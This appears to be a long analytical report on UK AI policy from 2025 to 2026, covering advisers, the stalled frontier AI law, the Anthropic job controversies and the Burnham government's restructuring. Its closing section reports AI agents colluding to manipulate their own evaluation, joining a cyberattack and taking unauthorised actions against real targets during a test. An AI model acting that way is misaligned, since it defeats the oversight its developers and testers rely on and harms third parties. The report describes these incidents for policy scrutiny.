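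| Growth | Expand the AI sector and support adoption, to raise productivity | "harness the technology" as it delivers "economic growth" |
| Britain's position | Strengthen "sovereign AI capability" | Make Britain "the leading nation" in gaining from AI and preparing for it |
| Companies and talent | Attract entrepreneurs; act as ambassador to AI companies | No mention |
| Safety, security or risk | No mention | Nothing explicit beyond "prepare for the impacts" |
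| Reports to | Prime minister and technology secretary | The same |
| Other public work | Chair of ARIA; member of AISI's advisory board | Chief technology officer of AISI, with her time split between the two jobs |

The government dropped "Opportunities" from the title and added "prepare" to the duties. The term "transformative AI" was also new. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI often use it for systems that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so its use suggests that officials expected more than better office software. But the government still put the benefits first and did not ask her to reduce any danger. The announcement's subheading was entirely about "unlocking the benefits of artificial intelligence".

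The notice is only a few sentences long, so its omissions prove little, and Leung may have dealt with the AI companies as often as Clifford did. Starmer's choice of Leung is better evidence, and it supports the moderating explanation more strongly than any of the other appointments. He could have hired another investor, but he chose someone who had spent her career in AI governance and would work part of each week at the institute that tested the models. She could warn him about a test result without going through DSIT first.

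AISI no longer had the full attention of Leung, its chief technology officer. She now worked for a prime minister who wanted the AI companies' investment while she helped to run the body that examined their products. Unlike Clifford's conflict of interest, which had been financial, hers came from doing two public jobs whose aims could conflict.

### What ministers credited to Leung

The fullest official account of Leung's work as adviser dates from September 2026, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said she had supported work on public services, national security and economic growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building AISI, setting up AI Growth Zones and reaching what he called a "landmark" AI agreement with Ukraine.

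The claim about Growth Zones needs some qualification. Clifford had proposed them, and the government chose the first zone seven months before Leung became adviser. The next three, for which Kendall took credit, followed Leung's appointment, so she may have helped to settle them. A minister's farewell to a colleague is not a reliable guide to who deserves credit, but it does show that ministers thought of her as someone who had worked on growth and were happy to say so.

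Narayan did not give details of the Ukraine deal. He probably meant the partnership that Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, agreed in Kyiv in August 2026. It covered the development and use of "AI-enabled military capabilities", according to the Ukrainian account in TNW's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*. Ukraine would contribute battlefield data and Britain AI expertise, and three British start-ups took part in the first pilot projects, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*.

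Helping to arrange the Ukraine partnership was very different from Leung's earlier research on how to regulate frontier AI and test it for extreme risks. AISI had worked with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory before to assess frontier models, whereas this partnership was meant to produce better military technology. Many people who worry about AI think arming Ukraine is right, but it is a different job from making AI safe. If Narayan described Leung's part in it accurately, it is better evidence for the recasting explanation than the renaming of AISI, since most of the institute's researchers went on doing the same work after the name changed.

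### Ilott's promotion and Beaumont's arrival

Ilott was also promoted in August 2025, becoming interim director general for AI at DSIT, one rank below the permanent secretary. According to his official UK government biography, the post covered "AI opportunities" and AISI. Ilott, who came from the safety side, now oversaw both areas, which the Conservatives had separated in 2023.

This could have helped AISI, since its founding director now had a say in how the department divided its money and ministers' time. It also gave Ilott reasons to compromise. If AISI had found a serious fault in a model made by a company that DSIT hoped would build a data centre, Ilott would have been responsible for both the tests and the relationship with the company. Nobody has described such a case, but the result would probably have stayed confidential.

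Ilott's promotion is weaker evidence of what Labour wanted than Leung's appointment, because able civil servants expect to move on after two years and he had no background in AI before 2023. But it does suggest that senior officials saw running AISI as good preparation for running all AI policy, including policy on growth.

Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director of AISI in autumn 2025, taking over from Ilott. AISI confirmed this only after journalists asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The article said the appointment seemed to "cement AISI's focus on national security" and would probably bring the institute closer to the intelligence agencies. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. His AISI biography mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents and advice on defence policy "in both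 Whitehall and Washington". It describes AISI as dealing with the "security risks" of AI.

Beaumont's appointment fits the institute's new name better than any other in these years. He came from GCHQ, whereas Ilott had come from the prime minister's office. GCHQ already had a connection to this work, as its director had sat on the advisory board of Ian Hogarth's taskforce in 2023. Beaumont told Transformer he wanted AISI to become "a lasting authority on AI security" and to collect evidence that would let government act "with proportion and confidence". The institute's research on autonomy and alignment continued under him, so he did not turn it into an arm of the intelligence services.

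His experience in Washington may have mattered as much as his experience in intelligence. In September 2025 Britain and the United States had agreed to develop the partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by working on standards and exchanging staff. Transformer predicted that managing this "delicate" relationship would be one of his main tasks. Kendall and Narayan had also just become the ministers responsible for AISI, so Leung and Ilott were among the few people in senior AI posts who remembered how the institute had begun.

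### De Zoete's return

De Zoete returned in March 2026 as DSIT's part-time adviser on AI and investment. This was another civil service post, though he was better known for his political work. Before advising Sunak, he worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and then as digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, according to Trendall.

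DSIT wanted him to attract foreign investment and help British technology companies grow, mainly by talking to investors and business leaders. Trendall understood that he would also represent Britain at international meetings and contribute to AI policy. The last two duties resemble his work for Sunak, when he helped negotiate the Seoul summit. But he was then Downing Street's lead on frontier AI, whereas Labour rehired him chiefly as a successful investor. His own announcement mentioned his stakes in more than a hundred start-ups and his hope of making Britain "the place for tech and AI", and praised the government's "great strides", but did not mention safety.

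Trendall asked DSIT how many hours de Zoete would work, at what grade and salary, whether the department had advertised the job, and whether it had considered anyone else. DSIT answered none of these questions and said only that it had followed civil service recruitment rules. It could have done so without holding a competition, because the rules don't require one for some temporary appointments. A government spokesperson called de Zoete "one of the UK's leading voices on AI". Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, welcomed the appointment and said de Zoete was "exactly what we need more of".

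It is a strange career for a Conservative strategist, and it shows how little party mattered in these appointments. De Zoete's appointment also raised the same difficulty as Clifford's, because he was to help bring money into British technology companies while owning shares in many start-ups. A year earlier, Democracy for Sale had shown how bad it could look when DSIT was reticent about such interests.

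### The law that did not come

The promised law on frontier AI would have done more for AISI than any of these appointments. Kyle said in July 2024 that he would consult on it "shortly", and ministers later moved the date to spring 2025. In the summer of 2025 Patrick Vallance, the science minister, said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted him in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025).

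Olney had asked Kyle when he would publish the consultation. In his reply, which she also quoted, he gave no date but said that through well-designed regulation "we can fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". Most of that sentence comes from the Action Plan, in which Clifford had also asked for a quick decision on frontier models. The department used Clifford's argument for regulation to avoid saying when it would regulate. This is one of the few visible examples of his direct influence on the handling of the law, though he probably did not intend his argument to be used this way.

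The delay had little to do with public opinion. In YouGov polling reported in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*, nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator, and three-quarters wanted AISI to have legal powers. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said every delay "puts us all at risk".

Kendall took over that month. In November a minister told the Lords that he could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). On 3 December Kendall told the Commons science committee that growth was her "No. 1 priority", followed by better public services, then children's online safety and skills for work. When Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked whether there would be an AI bill, Kendall replied that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act"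 rather than a bill that covered everything, which Onwurah said sounded like a no.

But Labour had never promised a comprehensive bill. Its manifesto pledge applied only to the few companies building the most powerful models. Kendall could have named frontier models as one of her specific areas, but her examples were growth, unspecified regulatory issues and the protection of children.

In a later written answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduced, the government repeated that sector regulators should deal with most AI systems. It added that existing laws, such as those on data and equality, already applied, and that AISI studied the most serious security risks. It said ministers would "not hesitate to act" if the evidence showed a need. This answer is reasonable for ordinary products but does not address AISI's dependence on developers for access to their models. Ministers could reply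 that the companies have cooperated so far, but that argument would fail if one of them refused access.

By spring 2026 ministers had also missed a later date. In *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article for Computer Weekly, Lord Holmes complained that the government had signalled a consultation for late autumn and then produced nothing. Holmes was promoting his own AI bill and wanted a much wider law than Labour had promised. But he pointed out that ministers themselves had accepted the need for new legislation on frontier AI, copyright and chatbots.

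The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), this would let businesses test AI products in "sandboxes" where the government had temporarily relaxed existing rules. Clifford had recommended sandboxes in the Action Plan. Ministers ignored his other request about regulation, which was for a quick decision on frontier models.

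Lawyers had blamed some of the delay on American reluctance to regulate, but that excuse became weaker in June. In a Lords debate on Holmes's bill, a peer said that the Trump administration had that week ordered developers to submit new frontier models for review, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*. If so, Britain, the first country to set up an institute to test such models, now asked less of their developers than the United States did.

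On 8 July Kendall appeared before the science committee again. She said she was proudest of the £500 million fund for British AI companies, a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, a ban on social media for under-16s, and her work for women in technology. She complained that Parliament took far too long to make laws about technology. Neither she nor the MPs raised the frontier AI law in almost two hours. The social media ban suggests the omission reflected ministers' priorities, since they were willing to take on large technology companies when enough parents demanded it.

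### What the advisers recommended

Little is known about what the summit-era advisers wanted from the law. Clifford asked for speed and for protection of AISI's relationship with the companies. Ilott and Leung called the law critical in November 2024, when they were running AISI. In August 2025, Leung became the prime minister's adviser and Ilott took charge of AI policy at DSIT. During their first year in those jobs, the government went from promising a law to leaving it out of its legislative programme.

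The two may have argued for the reform in private and lost, or they may have decided that the voluntary system was working and that a fight with the companies was not worth having. Neither has said. This was the one reform that AISI's own leaders had publicly called critical, and having two of them close to power did not get it passed. The musicians, film-makers and newspapers who opposed the copyright exemption had nobody comparable inside government, but they got the pause they wanted. Their task was easier, because it is simpler to stop a government from changing the law than to make it pass one. They also had a large and famous constituency, which AISI lacked.

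On 24 July 2026 Burnham's new government announced that responsibility for AISI would move from DSIT to the centre of government (UK government, *AI to power change at the heart of government*). Kyle had promised almost exactly two years earlier to give the institute a permanent remit in law, but it still had none, so ministers could move it without asking Parliament.

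## Moves from government to AI companies

Between June 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic hired three people who had worked on AI policy in Rishi Sunak's government: first Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's Downing Street chief of staff, then Sunak himself, and then Matt Clifford. AISI tests Anthropic's Claude models, and DSIT had chosen the company to help build an assistant for GOV.UK. Each move raised doubts about whether the state could stay independent of a company it both tested and paid.

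### The rules on jobs after office

Former ministers and senior officials must ask for advice before they take an outside job. Until October 2025 they asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which applied the government's Business Appointment Rules. The rules have one version for former ministers and another for former Crown servants, including civil servants, diplomats, members of the armed forces and special advisers.

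The advisory committee considered whether a job looked like a reward for something the applicant had done in office, and whether the employer would gain confidential information or unfair access to the applicant's former colleagues. It could then attach conditions. These usually bar the applicant from ever using privileged information and, for two years after leaving office, from lobbying the government or advising the employer on government contracts. The rules define lobbying as any communication, anywhere, with ministers, officials or special advisers that aims to influence a decision, policy or contract.

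These conditions are hard to enforce. Under the Ministerial Code, former ministers should follow the committee's advice, but a prime minister enforces the code mainly by dismissing people, and someone who has already left can't be dismissed. In its letters on Sunak and Booth-Smith, the committee set out no penalty for breaking the conditions. It reminded both men that they were personally responsible for behaving properly, obtained a written promise from Anthropic, and published its advice so that outsiders could notice a breach.

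The government closed the committee in October 2025, within days of the letter on Sunak. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those of officials and special advisers.

The advisory committee also considered the case of Michelle Donelan, who had set up AISI as technology secretary. She wanted to advise on online safety and free speech at Fullbrook Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include AI and cybersecurity companies. *Advice Letter Michelle Donelan Advisor Fullbrook Strategies* records that she had been responsible for AI and online safety policy and had met companies interested in the subject. It also records that she promised not to advise on British matters, and that the firm confirmed in writing that it would keep her away from its lobbying.

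### The letters on Booth-Smith and Sunak

Booth-Smith took a full-time job in external affairs at Anthropic. He described the work as helping the company develop its policies and reach new organisations across Europe, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025), published on 24 June. He had applied through an open advertisement. His only contact with the company while in office was a meeting in May 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which he attended as an observer without speaking. The committee therefore saw little risk that the job was a reward.

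The committee worried more about Booth-Smith's influence, because Anthropic was building a presence in Britain and wanted to offer its services across government. The Cabinet Office warned that he might help the company through his contacts and his knowledge of government contracts. The committee set six conditions. For two years he could not advise on any policy he had been specifically involved in or responsible for at No 10, or lobby contacts he had made in other governments to win business. He could not deal with the British government on Anthropic's behalf unless it approached him. Anthropic had hired somebody else to manage its relationship with the government.

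Sunak told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments that his part-time job at Anthropic was "akin to operating as an internal think tank". He would advise the company's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends and give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak, updated on 9 October, called him "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit and noted that he had announced the creation of AISI. Apart from any encounters at large events, he had met Anthropic only once, at the May 2023 meeting. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company, so the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

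The committee was right to clear Sunak of a personal favour, but its test is not well suited to AI policy. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a decision about all of them greatly affects each one. The voluntary system Sunak chose at Bletchley let Anthropic and its rivals decide how much testing to accept. The committee acknowledged that some of his policies could be seen as helping such a company "directly or indirectly", so it restricted his role. For two years from leaving office, he could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his work as prime minister. He could not initiate contact with the British government for Anthropic.

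In both letters, the committee treated Anthropic's dealings with the government as a reason for caution. It pointed to the company's February 2025 agreement with DSIT and, in Sunak's case, also to a research partnership on safeguarding AI that July. Both men had left office by then, so neither could have arranged these deals. The committee described the February agreement differently in each letter. In Booth-Smith's, it reported the Cabinet Office's view that DSIT had signed the agreement for all departments "in order to deploy the Claude model" and its expectation that more contracts might follow. In Sunak's, it called the agreement a "non-binding collaborative partnership". The text of the agreement supports the second description, but the first indicates what officials thought the agreement was for.

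Sunak and Booth-Smith both argued that their knowledge was out of date because the government had changed. Sunak's examples included the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the renaming of AISI. These were weak support for his argument, since his former summit representative had written the plan and AISI had kept its leaders. The committee accepted that the change of government and the time that had passed reduced the risk. That assumption is less reasonable in AI than in most areas of policy, because many of the same people were still in their posts.

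The two-year conditions ran from each man's last day in office, so they expired in July 2026. They no longer confine Sunak to geopolitics or bar Booth-Smith from all contact with the government. The ban on using privileged information remains. Separate parliamentary rules against paid lobbying also still apply, because Sunak is an MP and Booth-Smith sits in the House of Lords. Two months after the conditions expired, Anthropic announced a third appointment from the same circle.

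### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic, as the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Parliament. Clifford had chaired ARIA since July 2022 and wanted to stay on. Officials at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which was created that summer and was now responsible for ARIA, assessed his plan to hold both roles under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. They decided that safeguards could make it acceptable. In August, Clifford agreed to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and to keep what he learned at ARIA from giving the company an advantage. The department's interim permanent secretary approved the arrangement.

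Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director for international affairs became public on Wednesday 2 September. He was to lead the company's work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would join a policy team of 70 under Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The job was full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. Clifford said in a statement that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish to have a say in them.

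Clifford's new territory was outside North America, so it appeared to include the British government, which he had advised until thirteen months earlier. Booth-Smith and Sunak had joined the company about as long after leaving government, and the advisory committee had kept both of them away from British ministers. But the committee's list of codes binding former Crown servants does not include one for outside experts whom ministers appoint directly, as they had appointed Clifford. McDonald's account of the safeguards does not mention the Business Appointment Rules or a ban on lobbying. Officials had concentrated on the post Clifford was keeping and seem to have paid less attention to the advisory job he had left.

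ARIA also held licences for technology from Anthropic and other AI suppliers, according to Sifted reporting relayed by The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had taken no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it and had no access to them. ARIA's executives had handled those discussions behind an "ethical wall", with outside lawyers. Anthropic's first public defence was that he would withdraw from any matter involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

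On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called Clifford's plan "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on research that often involves AI. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what protected ARIA's independence, and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would ever be too serious to manage by having someone leave the room.

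Clifford decided to resign on Sunday 6 September and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want the job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work", Times Higher Education reported. According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah had no power to remove him, but pressure from MPs seems the most likely reason he gave up one of the jobs four days after announcing, on Wednesday, that he would do both. A few critical statements and one letter were enough to undo an arrangement that officials had spent August preparing. The Next Web overstated the opposition when it wrote that "Parliament disagreed" with the department, because MPs had not voted on anything.

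Onwurah called the resignation the right decision and repeated her questions. On the same Monday, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, sent six questions to Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary of state. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to the public. He wanted it to publish its assessment and asked whether it would review the rules on moves from senior policy jobs to technology companies. He also complained that nobody in the department had told his committee about the resignation.

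### The interim arrangement

Reynolds asked Clifford to stay on as ARIA's chair until 6 November so that the department could look for a successor, and he agreed. He would chair the public research funder for two more months while working full-time for one of its suppliers. Soon after the resignation, The Next Web wrote that the only real change was an end date. On 18 September, the deadline Onwurah had set, McDonald replied to her with new and considerably stricter safeguards. The table compares them with his summary of the August agreement.

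| Subject | Agreed in August | Agreed for the period to 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Clifford stays out of those that could benefit Anthropic | He also stays out of those that could influence the wider AI sector to Anthropic's disproportionate benefit |
| Information | Nothing he learned as chair may be used to Anthropic's advantage | The same, and he keeps sensitive government information confidential |
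| Partnerships | No general ban mentioned | ARIA and Anthropic agree none during the period |
| Publicity and fundraising | Not mentioned | He may not use the chair to support Anthropic's profile or fundraising |
| Public positions | Not mentioned | He reports any Anthropic position that could seem to conflict with his duties at ARIA |
| Checks | The department keeps the safeguards under review | ARIA also reports to the department every fortnight |

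The ban on partnerships was the most important addition. The August safeguards relied on Clifford to withdraw from any matter involving his employer, while the new ones barred ARIA from making any deal with Anthropic, even if he took no part in it. The ban was easier to enforce, but it meant that a public body gave up possible partnerships because of its chair's other job.

McDonald was open about the dates and safeguards, but he did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to manage, and he did not enclose the August assessment. He wrote that he was confident in the new safeguards and had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. His only comment on the succession was that the department would begin arranging to appoint a new chair during the transition. He left her questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

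Outsiders would have found it hard to check whether any of these safeguards worked, because ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law. Its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, acknowledged the exemption to MPs in September 2025 but said that the agency did not treat it as "a mandate to operate in secret". In the same session, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Gur said that programme directors choose research projects and the chief executive approves them. If a chair has little to do with individual grants, he can easily stay out of them. But a chair also helps to choose the chief executive and hears about plans before they are public, and it is harder to avoid being involved in these ways.

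### From the companies into government

People also moved from AI companies to government. Jade Leung joined AISI from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, having earlier worked at OpenAI. AISI could hardly have done its work without such recruits, because people who know how companies train AI models and where their safeguards tend to fail have mostly learned it by working for those companies.

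These moves also carry risks. A tester may know the people whose work they are testing, as Irving knew his former co-author Dario Amodei of Anthropic, or may expect to return to the companies one day for a much larger salary. A government could reduce these risks by refusing to hire from the companies or by forbidding its testers to join them later, but its testers would then probably understand less. When Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026, ministers kept her on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office.

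This argument is much stronger for hiring technical staff from the companies than for Anthropic's appointments from government. Anthropic already employed many people who understood its models. Sunak, Booth-Smith and Clifford offered it experience of governments and of how ministers make decisions. The usual restrictions on former officials mainly cover lobbying and contracts, so they would seriously limit a head of international affairs but cause a machine-learning researcher little difficulty. The state could therefore be stricter about policy jobs without deterring the scientists it needs.

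### A closed network or a small pool of talent

Critics of Clifford's move thought it showed that the same people were making AI policy, overseeing the companies and then working for them. Beeban Kidron, the peer who had fought the government over copyright, told the Guardian that rebuilding trust required a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens. The Next Web also listed Sunak's second job, at Microsoft, and the OpenAI job held by George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had worked at Meta until 2025.

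Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, made the more practical objection that someone who joins a company soon after working on a sensitive policy takes detailed knowledge of it with them. He argued that this can weaken the state when it later wants to argue for caution. This could happen without anyone leaking a document, because an adviser learns which ministers worry about a law and which arguments persuade the Treasury, and still knows these things after changing jobs. The concern is fairly serious in Clifford's case because he had sat on AISI's advisory board and advised two governments on AI.

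openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) objected on behalf of British industry. Its article of 8 September argued that start-ups would now have to compete with the country's "best-connected AI lobbyist", who was supposed to have been their champion against American dominance. There is something in this, given how strongly Clifford had argued for British AI companies. But Anthropic also buys from British companies, and in August it had signed a $45 billion computing deal with one of them, Nscale. Clifford's move is an embarrassment for the policy of building national champions, and it would damage that policy if he helped Anthropic to win public money or contracts that might have gone to British firms. Nobody has shown that he did.

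No one has shown that Clifford, Sunak or Booth-Smith misused information, or that any of them favoured Anthropic while in office. The Next Web, which was critical of the department, wrote that nobody had accused Clifford of impropriety. Clifford had stopped advising the prime minister a year before officials heard about the Anthropic job, which makes it less likely that he was seeking a reward while he was an adviser. But ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law and much of AISI's work is secret, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

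Clifford's defenders can fairly say that few people understand both frontier AI and government, but this is a poor reason for having allowed ARIA's chair to work full-time for one of its suppliers. In 2025 he told MPs that a "relatively small number of people" were qualified to be ARIA's chief executive, but he then said that 330 people had applied and that they were the strongest field he had seen for any job. Scarcity might have justified a short handover, which the department eventually arranged.

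On 9 September, a week after Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model for testing to AISI, the British institute he had helped to create. The refusal counts against the simplest version of the network theory, in which old colleagues arrange matters between themselves. It is also a reason to worry about the voluntary system, because AISI had no legal power to require testing, and its many personal connections with Anthropic had not secured access to the model.

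## The Burnham government and renewed warnings about control of AI

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the week of 20 July 2026. Within days he abolished DSIT, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. He said that week that he wanted AI to power "a new industrial revolution". Four months later he told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and read them part of a letter in which AISI's leaders warned that AI might outgrow people's ability to control it.

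### The end of DSIT

The government explained the changes on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK.

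Burnham put the AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also houses No 10. It is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 and has a different purpose. When ministers announced its chair on 24 July, they said it would direct AI strategy, "transform public services" and unlock growth. They again used the Vaccines Taskforce as their model. The announcement had one sentence on AISI, about its move, and did not mention the dangers AISI studies.

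Ministers argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong with the departments that can use them. They kept AI strategy at the centre because a unit that answers to the prime minister can get other departments to act. This is a good argument about adoption, because most of the public services that might use AI belong to departments that DSIT could advise but not instruct.

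AISI also stood to gain from moving to the Cabinet Office, where its leaders were closer to the prime minister and no longer had to rely on one adviser with two jobs to reach him. But it had the same conflict of interest there as in DSIT. The Cabinet Office also became responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, so the people testing the models still shared a department with the people who wanted to use them.

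It is also unclear who runs the taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it. Patrick Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, and it sits with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state. Ministers had praised the Vaccines Taskforce for its "clear accountability", which this arrangement does not obviously provide.

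Narayan attends cabinet, and ministers said this brought AI to the cabinet table for the first time. That claim was slightly overstated, because the technology secretary had been a full cabinet member with a department since 2023. Narayan has a narrower brief than the technology secretary had and can give AI more attention, but he has no department of his own. He divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department, while the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, is responsible for online harms.

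On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked in July for a meeting and had received no confirmation until that week. The delay covered the summer holidays and the reorganisation, so it may have been only an administrative mix-up.

Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, predicted on 23 July that Burnham would struggle to balance "domestic priorities with a sharpening geopolitical environment". The taskforce's brief was almost entirely domestic, but by the autumn most of what Burnham said about AI concerned other countries and foreign companies.

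### Who got the posts

| Person | Part in the work of 2023 | Post before July 2026 | New post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Vallance | None in the summit team | Science minister | Chair of the AI Taskforce |
| Kanishka Narayan | None | AI minister | AI minister attending cabinet; leads the taskforce |
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the Frontier AI Taskforce | Interim director general for AI at DSIT | Director general of the AI Taskforce |
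| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser | Part-time adviser on AI and investment at DSIT | Director of AISI |
| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the Frontier AI Taskforce | Senior official at AISI | A director of AISI |
| Jade Leung | Joined the Frontier AI Taskforce's staff | Prime minister's AI adviser; chief technology officer of AISI | Vice-chair of AISI; security adviser to the AI Taskforce |

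Vallance was only loosely connected to the summit group. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 until the spring of 2023, and left before Sunak announced the summit. He later returned as a Labour minister, and was still saying in 2025 that the government would legislate on AI. Like the 2023 organisers, he has experience of running projects quickly from inside government, since ministers credited him with leading the Vaccines Taskforce. He was also given a second job, as chair of a project to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge, and welcomed both appointments as a commitment to "realising the opportunities of AI".

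Ilott was now running an AI taskforce for the second time in three years. Hogarth's team had asked him to help scientists examine dangerous models, and his job on Burnham's taskforce was to get AI into public services. Both jobs require much the same skill at getting things done in Whitehall, which may be why officials chose him for both.

De Zoete's appointment is the most surprising. DSIT hired him in March to talk to investors, and by early September he was director of AISI, a post Adam Beaumont had held on an interim basis. He had never been a safety researcher, but he had led work on the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute. AISI depends on the goodwill of AI companies, so it made some sense to choose a director who already knew how to deal with them. His start-up investments called for the kind of arrangement Hogarth had made in 2023.

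Sources differ on Burnikell's title. AISI called him and de Zoete its "Directors" when it put their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website. The same web page still placed the institute in DSIT, four months after Burnham had abolished the department. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) called de Zoete the director and Burnikell the research director. AISI's own description is the better guide, but it does not make them joint heads. "Director" is also a civil service grade that several people in one organisation can hold, and the Business and Trade Committee addressed only de Zoete as AISI's head.

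Leung got her two posts on 23 September, when she gave up her full-time work, according to the Cabinet Office. Her title of vice-chair implies that AISI still had a chair, but it is unclear whether this was still Ian Hogarth, who had held the position since the institute began. It is also unclear who replaced Leung as the prime minister's own adviser. The government had said in July that such an adviser would support the taskforce, so Burnham evidently meant to have one.

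### A summer of incidents

In July, OpenAI lost control of many of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, cooperated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, according to the German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). About 700 then took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

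AISI had its own incident on 28 July. Its staff were testing whether several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had given them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

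To its credit, the institute published its account a week later. But it had set up the test itself to find out what the agents could do, and they still reached real targets before anyone noticed. This gives reason to doubt that even expert testers can contain such systems. The incident also gave AISI first-hand experience of the problem that its directors described to Burnham in November.

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the Hugging Face attack. Her letter, which the House of Commons published, is better known for its questions about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic, but she raised the attack first. She asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or ministers were considering "additional statutory requirements".

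At prime minister's questions, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then asked Burnham about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, had just said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten the survival of humanity within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Koopman (2026) reported on 23 September, in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, that Burnham wanted governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions about AI, and that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote common rules.

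### The measures of October

Narayan announced the government's security measures at Imperial College London on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and ministers would now extend the projects. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised support for AI verification, meaning ways for outsiders to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system.

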